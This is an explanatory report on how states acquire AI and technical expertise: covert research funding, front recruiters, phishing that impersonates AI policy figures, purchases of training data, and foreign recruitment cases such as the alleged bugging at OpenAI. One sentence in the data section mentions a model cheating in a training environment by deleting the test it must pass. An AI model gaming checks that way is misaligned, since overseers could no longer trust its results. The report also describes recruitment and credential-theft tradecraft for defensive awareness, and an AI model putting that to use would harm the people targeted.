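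Funding research probably helps an intelligence service most by letting it choose the topic. A service has practical problems that ordinary funders have no reason to prioritise. For example, social media sites compress uploaded photographs, which usually destroys a message hidden by the simple method. A service that wanted to reach agents through those sites could present this as a general question about making hidden data survive compression, and an academic would see an interesting technical problem. The method could still work after publication, because a well-designed one depends on a key that only the sender and receiver hold, much as published encryption methods do. Other researchers would also test it for free by trying to detect the messages.

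The funder also sees results early. The journal received the first of the two surveys on 31 December 2021 and published it on 16 June 2022. The second took nearly seven months. A funder who receives progress reports could learn of results even longer before publication, though many computer scientists shorten the gap by posting drafts online. Progress reports can also describe failed experiments, which journals rarely publish.

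A joint project also shows the funder, over several months, who understands a subject, who answers questions freely and who needs money. In steganography, those people could include experts who know which hidden messages Western software can detect. An honour or a second grant keeps the relationship going. Arthur Gau felt obligated after receiving a few thousand dollars in cash, and a researcher whose laboratory depended on a grant might find it even harder to refuse a small request.

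All three advantages are smaller when another funder would have paid for the same work. A general paper on image recognition adds very little to the thousands published each year, and everyone can use it, including British intelligence. A project is more worrying if an ordinary funder would not have chosen it, or if the researchers passed on code, data and failed experiments along with the paper. MI5's four subjects probably include both kinds of work.

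The loss to frontier AI is probably modest, because most university academics don't have the results of expensive training runs, which are the secrets labs most want to protect. CGTRI's grants, as MI5 describes them, look better suited to improving the MSS's tools than to helping China build a leading language model.

### A similar institute

Outside analysts had already identified another Chinese research institute, the Beijing Institute of Electronics Technology and Application (BIETA), as a likely front for the MSS. In *BIETA*, the web version of a study by the security company Recorded Future (2025), Thorne concluded from public sources that the institute is "almost certainly affiliated" with the MSS. Thorne thought the MSS very likely leads BIETA, and that the institute is likely a public face for the ministry's First Research Institute.

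The Hacker News (2025) reported that at least four people at BIETA had clear or possible links to MSS officers, and that the institute had a relationship with the University of International Relations, which is known for its own MSS links. BIETA probably dates from 1983, the year China created the MSS, according to SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Exposes Role of Beijing Research Institute in China’s Cyber Operations*.

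BIETA also works on steganography, and Recorded Future's report covers the technique's use in Chinese hacking operations. A subsidiary imports foreign software for steganography, military simulation and network security testing. The report treats both these imports and BIETA's academic activities as forms of technology transfer.

The BIETA case makes MI5's account of CGTRI more plausible, because it suggests that the MSS has used a research institute as a front for its technical work before, in one of the same subjects. It isn't evidence about CGTRI, and the two bodies seem to do different jobs. BIETA develops, imports and sells technology, while MI5 describes CGTRI mainly as a source of grants. Thorne's reasoning is easier to check than MI5's, since it rests on public records.

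### The two offences

MI5 pointed academics to two offences in the National Security Act 2023, which Parliament passed to deal with modern foreign spying. Stan (2026) explains them plainly in *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*.

Section 3 makes it an offence to assist a foreign intelligence service. It covers deliberate help, as well as conduct that a person knows, or "ought reasonably to know", is likely to give such a service material help. The help must relate to the service's activities in the United Kingdom, or to activities elsewhere that harm British safety or interests. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

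Section 17 covers obtaining a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service, with the same test of knowledge. The benefit can be money, information or anything that might lead to a financial gain. An honour with a cash prize would probably qualify, but a purely honorary title is more arguable. Fair payment for goods or services is exempt unless supplying them is a crime, so whether a normal research contract is exempt depends largely on whether the research breaks section 3. Helen received no money, so section 3 would be her main concern.

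Before 30 September, a prosecutor would have struggled to prove that an academic ought to have known about CGTRI's links to the MSS, since MI5 says the institute obscured them. Wonkhe argues that, since publication, anyone doing research with CGTRI's support can be said to know, or to have had reason to know, about those links.

That goes slightly too far, because the Act judges people in the light of "other matters known to them". Reading a warning about CGTRI doesn't tell someone that CGTRI is behind a particular project. The table applies this reasoning to three situations. The table is an interpretation, since no court seems to have ruled on a case like these.

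| What the academic knows | Work before the alert | Work that continues after it |
|---|---|---|
| CGTRI is paying, and it serves the MSS | Section 3 could already apply | Section 3 could apply |
| CGTRI is paying, but not that it has MSS ties | Hard to prosecute | Risky, because the ties are now public |
| Nothing about CGTRI's role | Almost certainly no offence | Probably no offence, unless other known facts point to CGTRI |

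Academics in the last row may not stay there for long. MI5 advised them to trace the money behind any work with Chinese institutions, and the government wrote to every university. If a professor then asks a Chinese partner about funding and gets an evasive answer, a court could take that knowledge into account. A professor who asks no questions would still be helping the MSS if MI5 is right, even if not asking looks safer.

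The alert can't change what people ought to have known in 2024, so it offers little basis for prosecuting old work done in good faith. Even for new work, prosecutors would have to show that the research was likely to give the MSS real help with spying that affects Britain. That would be hard for a theoretical paper and easier for a working tool that a laboratory built to CGTRI's specifications.

Naming one institute also has limited effect. If CGTRI's backers set up another under a new name, its partners would again have no public information about who was behind it.

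### How ministers, universities and China responded

MI5 advised universities to review their links with CGTRI immediately and told anyone continuing the work to get legal advice. Security minister Dan Jarvis went further, writing to university heads to ask them to help staff "end all arrangements" with the institute, as ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026) reported. Jarvis also called international partnerships vital to British research, and the government still wants closer economic ties with China.

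Universities did not contest the warning. Universities UK, which represents 142 institutions, said they take research security "extremely seriously" (McDonogh, 2026, *MI5 issues rare security alert accusing China of espionage*). Wonkhe thought it very unlikely that a university would knowingly do research for a foreign intelligence service, but criticised universities for failing to gather information about their partners. Security officials usually raise such matters privately with university leaders, and Wonkhe suspected that they had gone public because this hadn't worked well enough.

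China's embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated" and made a formal protest. It told British intelligence to stop undermining research cooperation, which it said was voluntary and lawful. Even if so, much of what MI5 said could still be true, since people can join a project voluntarily and lawfully without knowing who is behind it. In its reported statements, the embassy didn't explain what CGTRI does or who controls it.

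China's security authorities have made a similar accusation against foreigners. In May 2025 the MSS announced that a scholar at a Chinese university had given sensitive data to a foreign non-governmental organisation, according to *State security authorities disclose espionage case involving Chinese scholar* (2025), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. In return, the scholar allegedly received help with publishing in well-known international journals, which an academic can value more than money.

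## False recruiters, paid reports and data purchases

An intelligence service that wants someone's knowledge can advertise a job. On 3 June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that China's military intelligence services were doing this on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* calls the warning their first joint bulletin of its kind. Military intelligence is separate from the MSS, which employed Xu Yanjun and, according to MI5, is behind CGTRI.

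### From a job advert to inside information

The bulletin, which the FBI published as *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, describes a sequence of five steps:

1. Intelligence officers or their associates pose as staff of a consultancy, think tank or recruitment firm that claims to be outside China. They advertise for foreign policy or defence analysts and rank the CVs by likely access to sensitive information.
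2. They may hold an online interview, in which they hide who they are and sometimes ask about government contacts.
3. The candidate writes a trial report on a broad subject, such as international trade or China's relations with another country.
4. The recruiter says the client needs more privileged information for any further reports. At some point the conversation usually moves to an encrypted messaging app.
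5. The recruit earns between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per report, often from the account of someone they have never met. More sensitive information may earn more.

The recruiter probably learns little from the trial report that isn't already public, but can see how well the candidate writes and whether they will take money without knowing who the client is. Suppose a recruiter pays $300 each for 100 trial reports, and five of the writers later share inside information. The recruiter has spent $30,000, or $6,000 per source, and the other 95 writers may never suspect anything.

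People who continue may not notice the change either. New Zealand's Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS) says in *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* that by the time people realise who they are dealing with, they have often shared things they otherwise wouldn't have.

The bulletin is the agencies' own account and names no company or recruit. It says some of the people involved have faced prosecution or lost their jobs or security clearances, but doesn't give a number. In 2022, McCallum and Wray mentioned two older European cases. In Estonia, a court convicted a NATO maritime scientist of passing information to Chinese handlers who claimed to work for a think tank. In Germany, a retired political scientist and his wife, who ran a foreign policy think tank, passed information to Chinese intelligence for almost ten years.

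The bulletin is mainly about defence and foreign policy and doesn't cover AI researchers. But the same method would work on them with little change, since a former employee could say from memory which published training methods the big labs actually use.

The agencies also warn that a buyer can combine small pieces of unclassified information. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the leading labs have abandoned a training method, and hires three consultants who are each right 80% of the time. If all three independently say that the labs have abandoned it, the probability rises to 0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%. Consultants who have heard the same gossip aren't independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

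The Canadian version, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Safeguarding our secrets*, lists warning signs including an "expert" post that needs little experience, a company with no physical address, payments from unconnected accounts and higher pay for non-public information. A competent front organisation could avoid most of these by renting an office and opening a company bank account, but it can't easily hide its interest in non-public information, because that is what it wants to buy.

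### MI5's figures and the alert to Parliament

In July 2021 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, said that foreign spies had made over 10,000 disguised approaches to people in Britain on professional networking sites (MI5, *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021*). In October 2023 he said that Chinese spies had tried to contact more than 20,000 people in Britain online (The Independent, *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale*).

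The earlier figure counts approaches by spies from any country, and the later one counts people whom Chinese spies tried to reach, so together they don't show that the problem doubled. Neither shows how many people replied or how many worked in technology. But McCallum warned in 2021 that people in high-tech businesses and advanced research would interest foreign spies more than they might think.

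On 18 November 2025 MI5 sent an espionage alert to members of both Houses of Parliament and their staff. It named two LinkedIn profiles that the Speaker of the House of Commons said were conducting "outreach at scale" for China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek. The security minister said others had approached economists, think-tank consultants and officials in the same way, according to PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure fabrication and malicious slander".

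The UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK* says the profiles are believed to belong to "legitimate headhunters" working for Chinese intelligence. If so, a target who confirmed that the recruiter was a real person with a real business would still have had to find out who the recruiter's client was to detect the approach.

### Hackers who proposed collaborations

In October 2026, the security company Proofpoint described a group of hackers who also began with a friendly offer but wanted passwords. Proofpoint calls the group TA419 and links it to China based on its malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets. Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

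*Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) reports that the hackers sent their first emails on 8 July. They posed first as Lynne Parker, a former senior White House science official, and then as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, a foreign policy expert. They invited people to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a Senate report on AI export controls, neither of which existed. The first messages were harmless, and the hackers sent a dangerous link only after the target replied.

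Woollacott (2026) reports in *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* that the link led to an imitation of a Microsoft file-sharing page with a fake login window. One-time security codes gave no protection, because the page passed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft's real servers. The login worked, while the hackers captured the password, the code and the session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in.

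One target, the former White House official Alex Engler, told Reuters that the email he received felt "slightly, nebulously off". He checked with others in the field and discovered the impostor. A similar check could expose most impersonators, because the real person can deny having sent the message. It works less well against a false consultancy, because there is no real person to ask.

A stolen email password gives access to what the victim and their correspondents have already written, including drafts and plans that none of them would have sold. An expert paid for a report instead answers the buyer's own question and can include judgements they have never written down. The buyer can also ask follow-up questions, which the expert may feel obliged to answer.

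Selling an opinion is usually legal, but opinions can still be revealing. The Nightly's *Secret ASIO report warns of journalist spies operating in Australia, infiltrating media* quotes an assessment by ASIO, Australia's domestic security agency, of an official who denied giving a contact any information. The agency thought the official's personal opinions could themselves contain privileged material of value to a foreign service.

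A single approach can seek both access to a target's mailbox and the target's expert views. According to Woollacott, the group also posed as a senior employee of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and asked an AI policy analyst for feedback on the military's use of Claude. An analyst who sent thoughtful comments but never clicked a link would have protected the mailbox but still given the group an unpaid assessment.

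The targets included experts on AI regulation and export controls, and Proofpoint said this choice suggested an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". The campaign is good evidence that hackers exploit the AI community's habits of collaboration, but it gives little reason to think these hackers were seeking training methods.

### Why data carries its maker's judgement

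A state can also buy expertise without asking an expert any questions, because some of what experts know ends up in the data they make. Take a company that wants to train a model to find faults in computer code. It could buy four kinds of product:

- A **dataset** of faulty programs and their corrections. Its maker has decided which examples are accurate, varied and difficult enough to keep.
- **Expert labels**, in which experienced programmers mark faults or say which of two explanations is better. Each label is a small professional judgement, and thousands of them can teach a model to imitate the pattern.
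- An **evaluation**, a set of test problems with a method of scoring. Its maker has decided what counts as success and, often, which problems current models fail.
- A **training environment**, a simulated workspace in which a model attempts a task and software scores the result. Its maker has to stop the model from cheating, for example by deleting the test it is supposed to pass, and knowing which tricks to expect takes experience.

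These products let a buyer use part of an expert's knowledge without the expert, but they leave out most of the reasoning. Suppose a team writes 10,000 tasks and sells the best 1,000. The buyer can guess some of the team's standards from those 1,000, but would learn much more about how to make the next set from the 9,000 rejected tasks and notes on why each one failed, which a sales department might consider worthless.

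Hugging Face's team ranked data as the biggest influence on a model, so these purchases could matter more than their price suggests. Buyers don't need a contract for material they can download for free, but good expert labels, hard evaluations and reliable environments are expensive to make. These materials probably lose value as models improve, because a model learns little from tasks it can already solve.

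### What is documented about buyers

The best records of sales to foreign buyers cover personal data, which can be useful for training but mostly doesn't contain expert judgement. California requires data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, to file annual disclosures. In March 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, identified 33 brokers that reported selling or sharing data with "foreign actors" in 2025, according to Lawfare. California's definition of the term includes businesses based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as well as governments, so it isn't possible to tell from the count how many of the sales went to a state.

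A company that sells programming tasks or graded proofs isn't a data broker in this sense, so the same disclosures wouldn't reveal its customers. Its contracts are usually private too. There is therefore very little public record of sales of labels, evaluations and environments to state-linked buyers, and the size of the trade is unknown.

McCallum and Wray described how a British precision engineering company, Smith's Harlow, sold know-how to a Chinese firm, Futures Aerospace. Under a 2017 deal, Futures paid £3 million for quality control procedures and training courses in the first of three planned technology transfers. After receiving more of the company's intellectual property, Futures abandoned the deal, and Smith's Harlow went into administration in 2020. McCallum presented this as part of a wider effort by the Chinese Communist Party, but he didn't say that the state had directed the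 purchase. The sale was open, and the procedures and courses contained the seller's judgement about how to do the work well, much as an evaluation does.

AI companies can also sell to the wrong customer without knowing it. In April 2026, the White House accused actors based mostly in China of hiding behind proxy accounts while copying American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

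### The American rule on bulk data

The US has restricted some data sales since 2025. A Justice Department rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), prohibits or limits transactions that could give certain countries access to sensitive personal data or government-related data. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, according to Proskauer's *DOJ Begins Enforcement of New Data Security Program* (2025). Enforcement began on 9 July 2025, and White & Case (2026) says every part of the rule has applied since 6 October 2025. Violators can face civil or criminal penalties.

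The rule also covers buyers with close ties to those countries. FTI Consulting's *The DOJ’s Data Security Program* lists foreign companies at least 50% owned by other covered buyers, foreign employees and contractors of covered companies, and foreigners who live mainly in one of the six countries. The Justice Department can also add names to a public list of covered buyers.

The rule covers AI training data only if the data is related to the US government or is sensitive personal data in bulk. Law360's *Evading DOJ Crosshairs As Data Security Open Season Starts* (2025) lists financial, location, biometric and health information among the kinds of sensitive personal data. Jenner & Block's *Myth Busters* says that one of the rule's aims is to deny adversaries data that could improve their AI, but the rule doesn't cover other kinds of data just because someone intends to train AI on them.

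The table applies that distinction to five products. It is an interpretation of the rule's scope, not legal advice or a court's view.

| Product for sale | Does the rule reach it? |
|---|---|
| Medical scans from a large number of American patients, which doctors have labelled for training | Probably, even without names |
| A large set of recordings or images from which software could identify Americans | Probably |
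| Mathematical proofs that professors have graded | Probably not |
| A test of how well models find faults in code | Probably not |
| A simulated office for training AI agents, filled with invented people | Probably not |

Removing patients' names from the scans wouldn't help the seller, because the rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data, according to Proskauer. The rule doesn't seem to cover the last three products, which are the most likely to contain a frontier lab's know-how. A trade secret claim, a confidentiality agreement or an export control might still block a particular sale, depending on what the product contains.

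Enforcement also looks light so far. Bloomberg Government's *US Companies Comb China Data Protocols as Regulators Crack Down* (2026) reported in March that US states had begun more than a dozen lawsuits and investigations citing data transfers to China, filling a gap federal agencies had left.

### A contract for 200 programming tasks

Suppose Marta designed coding tests at a frontier lab in California until last year and now freelances. A consultancy in Singapore offers her $8,000 for 200 new programming tasks, each with software to check the answer and a short note on why current models fail. The contract describes the client only as "a technology company". Marta writes everything from scratch and uses no confidential material.

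Two months later the consultancy offers $10,000 for another 50 tasks, "as close as possible to the kind your former team found most useful". That is $200 per task, five times the earlier rate, for about the same amount of writing. The extra $160 per task looks like payment for what she learned at the lab, which her confidentiality agreement probably covers.

The bulk-data rule wouldn't stop either order, because the tasks contain no personal data. Marta would have to find out about the buyer herself, preferably before she accepts the first order.

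| Marta's question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who will use the tasks, and can the contract name them? | A company she can contact independently | No name, but a higher fee |
| Who owns the consultancy, and who owns its owners? | Names that match public company records | A chain that ends with an unknown company |
| Whose account will pay me? | The consultancy's | A stranger's |
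| Would the client buy the same tasks from someone who had never worked at a lab? | Yes, if they were good enough | No, it wants her particular experience |
| Can I show the contract to my former employer? | Yes, perhaps without the price | No, or the offer disappears |

Legitimate firms arrange paid calls between investors and industry specialists, and they often keep the investor's name private, so an unnamed client isn't strong evidence of a front organisation. Marta should ask more questions if a firm won't name its client, but she may not need to walk away.

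Checking who owns the consultancy also has limits. The consultancy would count as a covered buyer under the American rule if a Hong Kong company owned 60% of it, but if the company owned only 45%, the consultancy could pass the ownership test and still be working for the same client.

The fourth question is probably the most useful, because good paperwork doesn't help the consultancy answer it. A client that only wants difficult tasks should accept them from any capable programmer. One that insists on a former lab employee may just want proof of quality, which Marta could provide with a sample. If the client still wants to know what her old team used, it is asking for the lab's knowledge.

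A dishonest consultancy could lie in answer to all five questions, and an honest one might not know where its client will send the tasks. Marta could ask for a clause that bans resale and names the final user. The clause would give her a written record of what the consultancy told her and grounds for a claim if the consultancy broke the agreement, but it wouldn't get the tasks back.

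## Recruitment by the Gulf states, Russia, Europe and the United States

Most of the cases so far involve China, which is also the country that American and British agencies have investigated most. Other governments also try to recruit foreign scientists, some through advertisements.

### Saudi Arabia and the highly cited list

Yudhijit Bhattacharjee, a journalist at *Science*, described one Saudi offer in *Saudi Universities Offer Cash in Exchange for Academic Prestige* (2011). King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah emailed Robert Kirshner, a Harvard astronomer, who at first thought the message was a scam. The university offered to pay him $72,000 a year as an adjunct professor to supervise a research group and spend a week or two a year on campus. It was flexible about the visit, but he had to add the university as a second affiliation on a public list of the world's most highly cited researchers.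 More than 60 scientists on the list had signed similar deals.

The list mattered because the Shanghai ranking, a widely used table of world universities, bases 20% of a university's score on how many listed researchers it has. Suppose the leading university has 200 and scores 100 points on this measure. If points were proportional to the number of listed researchers, a university that persuaded 20 people to add its name would gain 10 points on the measure and 2 points overall. At Kirshner's rate, that would cost $1.44 million a year, far less than hiring 20 such professors full time.

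The ranking's compilers later decided to count only a researcher's primary affiliation. A Saudi university that wanted the credit then needed scientists to list it ahead of their main employer, which lost that credit. In 2023 the University of Córdoba suspended the chemist Rafael Luque for 13 years without pay because he held research posts at King Saud University in Riyadh and a university in Moscow while on a full-time Spanish contract. Luque told El País that Córdoba would fall 300 places without him.

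By 2021 King Abdulaziz and King Saud universities were both in the Shanghai ranking's top 150. Bought affiliations cannot fully explain these rankings, since both universities were also publishing much more. The deals probably transferred very little expertise, because researchers can pass on little tacit knowledge in a fortnight. The part-time Chinese contracts that the NSF published demanded far more, including patent targets and a claim on the recruit's results.

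### An AI university in Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi paid for AI students and researchers to come and stay. In 2019 it announced the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate university devoted to AI, and the first students started in January 2021 on full scholarships. The university's president, Eric Xing, was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. MBZUAI recruited most of its faculty from abroad, and they teach and run laboratories in the emirate, so students learn by working beside them.

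The gains show up in later models. In 2023 MBZUAI worked with Cerebras, an American chip company, and a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 to release Jais, an Arabic and English language model with 13 billion parameters. Arabic text is scarce online, so the developers trained the model on about 116 billion tokens of Arabic and 279 billion of English and code, hoping that skills learned from English would carry over to Arabic. Two years later MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba had made freely available.

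Neither was a frontier model. The emirate had bought its chips from an American company and built K2 Think on a Chinese company's model. The university supplied people who could put the chips and model to use, whom a country with money but few AI researchers would otherwise have lacked.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, worked as an engineer at OpenAI from July 2025 until the company fired him in October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of bugging a conference room. They have not charged him with working for Saudi Arabia or with stealing trade secrets, and he has pleaded not guilty to the one charge he faces.

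The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. On 30 September OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. People who met there often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, and he was not authorised to use the room.

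Investigators also say that Alfozan used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a continuous recorder, listen to it live and encrypt its memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reports that prosecutors found hundreds of audio files on his computer and say that what he meant to do with them "remains under investigation". The Justice Department released camera footage from 5 October, five days after OpenAI found the recorder. Press captions differ on whether it shows Alfozan planting a device or looking behind a television where one had been.

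The charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. It carries up to five years in prison and doesn't require prosecutors to prove a motive or a foreign customer.

### The Saudi contacts

The claims of foreign recruitment come mostly from the argument over bail. In a memo filed on 18 October, prosecutors said that Alfozan was in "frequent communication" with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who had repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. According to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report, Alfozan replied on WhatsApp that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock had vested, meaning he fully owned the shares in his pay.

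On those facts alone, this was ordinary courting. Someone with money offered an engineer a job at home, and he wanted his shares first. Prosecutors haven't said whether the royal was acting for the state, for a company or independently. If Alfozan had waited for his stock and then resigned, he could have legally taken the job with everything he remembered. A recorder in the executives' room could have captured information he didn't get from his own work, including strategy, but nobody has shown that he meant to pass it to the royal or anyone else.

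Prosecutors also said that he was "mere days" from fleeing. He had one-way tickets to Riyadh for 12 October, three days after his arrest. His wife and baby son left the day after the arrest, on tickets that a Saudi military official had booked and paid for. His lawyers answered that he had bought the original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, to spend about two months of paternity leave with family. They added that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview the following month.

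On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered the Saudi engineer held, finding a "significant" risk that he wouldn't appear in court, Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered in a letter to pay his entire bail. Tse asked whether the offer would apply even at $10 million, and compared the letter to a blank cheque.

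The consulate's letter is good evidence that Alfozan could leave if he wanted to, but poor evidence that he was a spy. Saudi consulates have paid bail for citizens in cases unrelated to intelligence. In Oregon, for example, the consulate put up $100,000 for a student charged over a fatal hit-and-run, who vanished shortly before his trial in 2017 and turned up in Saudi Arabia. The help for Alfozan's family is also ambiguous, because a government would want to get an agent's family out but might also help any well-connected family in trouble.

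In November David Rizk, Alfozan's lawyer, asked again for his client's release, writing that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that Rizk seemed to presume the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

On 24 November Tse granted release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. Alfozan had to pay $500,000, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, arguing that his Saudi contacts still gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal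 Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives 3 December as the hearing date.

| Claim | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alfozan hid a recorder to capture conversations | Charged; he pleads not guilty |
| A Saudi royal tried to recruit him to an AI venture | Prosecutors allege it in bail filings; not an offence |
| A Saudi military official paid for his family's flight | Prosecutors allege it in bail filings; not an offence by him |
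| He stole trade secrets | No charge |
| He acted as an agent of Saudi Arabia | No charge |

Officials said much more when they announced the arrest. The director of national intelligence spoke of protecting intellectual property from "foreign threats", and the head of the FBI called such work a counterintelligence priority. A reader of the announcement alone could easily have thought the charge was espionage.

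Saudi Arabia did recruit inside an American technology company a decade earlier. Ahmad Abouammo worked at Twitter, where he helped influential users in the region. At a company meeting in London in December 2014, a Saudi official gave him a luxury watch, which he later tried to sell for $42,000, according to papers filed at the US Supreme Court (2026). After the meeting, the official emailed him a file about an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the US Department of Justice charged that Abouammo and a colleague passed private user data to Saudi officials interested in dissidents.

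A jury convicted Abouammo of acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors also charged him with obstruction for sending federal agents false documents about his payments. According to Law360's *Ahmad Abouammo, Petitioner v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that they had to bring the obstruction charge in Washington state, where he sent the documents, and not in California. Abouammo received the watch before the request, just as Arthur Gau received cash and a river cruise before his. But the Saudis wanted to identify critics, which takes no engineering skill, and the case is not evidence about Alfozan.

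### Russia and the staff of a defence company

From 2010, Russia recruited openly through "megagrants", which offered up to 150 million roubles to scientists from anywhere in the world who would set up a laboratory at a Russian university and spend at least four months a year there. American prosecutors described something very different in the charge they brought in November 2026.

Igor D'iu, a Russian citizen, allegedly crossed into the United States from Mexico in the summer of 2026 after contacts on Telegram recruited him. They allegedly sent him money and instructions, and told him the work was for "the Motherland". A grand jury has indicted him for conspiring to act, and acting, as an unregistered agent of Russia, and for interstate stalking and identity document fraud. No court has tried these allegations. Agents arrested him on 30 October, and he has been in custody since his first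 court appearance on 2 November, according to Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026).

Prosecutors don't name the company in the indictment, but *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) identifies it as Palantir, which makes data and AI software for armed forces, including Ukraine's. D'iu allegedly compiled files on employees and their families. *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine* (Miller) reports that his contacts sent him to a coffee shop near the Palo Alto office to identify staff and photograph their laptop screens, and told him where to place his own laptop so that others could use it to reach nearby networks. In early September he followed a female employee for almost 30 miles, until she sought help from a police car.

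Russia allegedly recruited D'iu, who had no expertise in AI. Prosecutors don't say that he offered any employee a job, a fee or friendship, so this isn't courting. The Moscow Times (2026) reports in *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as 'Foreign Agent'* that the US attorney described an operation to "target and harass" staff because their company was helping Ukraine. Details of where people live, who their relatives are and what they work on could help someone else approach them later, but the charges don't allege this. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) groups the case with Alfozan's and reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walls off parts of its offices. Staff trained only to recognise generous invitations would be unprepared for someone photographing their screens.

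### Europe's open offers

On 5 May 2025, while the Trump administration was cutting American research budgets, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen launched Choose Europe for Science at the Sorbonne in Paris. The Commission promised €500 million over three years to attract researchers. Winners of European Research Council grants can claim extra money when they move to the EU to set up a laboratory, and the Commission used part of the €500 million to double that sum to €2 million. Aix-Marseille University had already advertised roughly 15 posts for American scientists who felt their work was under threat, and received about 300 applications.

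Like the open parts of the Thousand Talents Plan, Europe's schemes offer a grant tied to relocation, a host institution and a better-funded laboratory. They do not have the plan's secrecy clauses, and a scientist who moves full time does not keep a second employer.

These schemes probably won't attract many people from frontier labs. A €2 million grant for equipment and staff is generous for an academic, but it would buy far less computing power than an engineer needs to train large models. If such a scheme did recruit a team with that experience, it would spread capability to countries that have very little of it, and few people in Washington would call it espionage.

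### American recruitment, open and secret

The United States has gained more from foreign scientists than any other country, mostly through its universities and companies, though the government has also deliberately helped. In October 2023 President Biden ordered agencies to make it easier for AI experts to get visas, but Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

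Earlier programmes were less open. After the Second World War, Operation Paperclip brought about 1,600 German scientists and engineers to the United States, including the rocket designer Wernher von Braun, and officials altered some of their files to hide Nazi records. The operation is a clear example of how a weapons capability can move with people, since the Germans brought years of experience that captured drawings alone couldn't supply.

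The CIA now appeals publicly to Chinese citizens. In October 2024 it published instructions in Mandarin on how to contact it safely, and in May 2025 it released two short films in which fictional Communist Party officials, fearing for their future under Xi Jinping, decide to get in touch. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said the aim was to recruit people who could help steal secrets. China's foreign ministry condemned the campaign.

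The films address officials rather than AI researchers, but a researcher at a state laboratory could also respond. The advertisement is public, but the relationship it leads to is secret, and the recruit would be committing a serious crime in China. Beijing would see an officer who met such a recruit abroad as doing much the same job as Xu Yanjun.

### What makes recruitment a proliferation worry

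If proliferation means only that a capability reaches a state that lacked it, MBZUAI is a better example than anything prosecutors have alleged at OpenAI, yet it is lawful and well advertised. Saudi Arabia's affiliation deals barely count under this definition, although they misled people who read the rankings. The spread of capability therefore can't justify concern on its own, because governments would then have to object to every new university that hires well.

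Secrecy about a contract helps show whether the researcher's employer is being wronged, whichever state wrote the contract. But as with the Chinese contracts, it is a poor measure of how much knowledge the researcher transfers.

A recruiting state's aims matter more, and they are harder to see. A government that wants an Arabic assistant for schools and one that wants to monitor its critics will hire many of the same language specialists. The Twitter case is a reason to take seriously the possibility that Saudi Arabia wants to monitor critics. A state's aims can also change after the researchers have arrived and taught their students.

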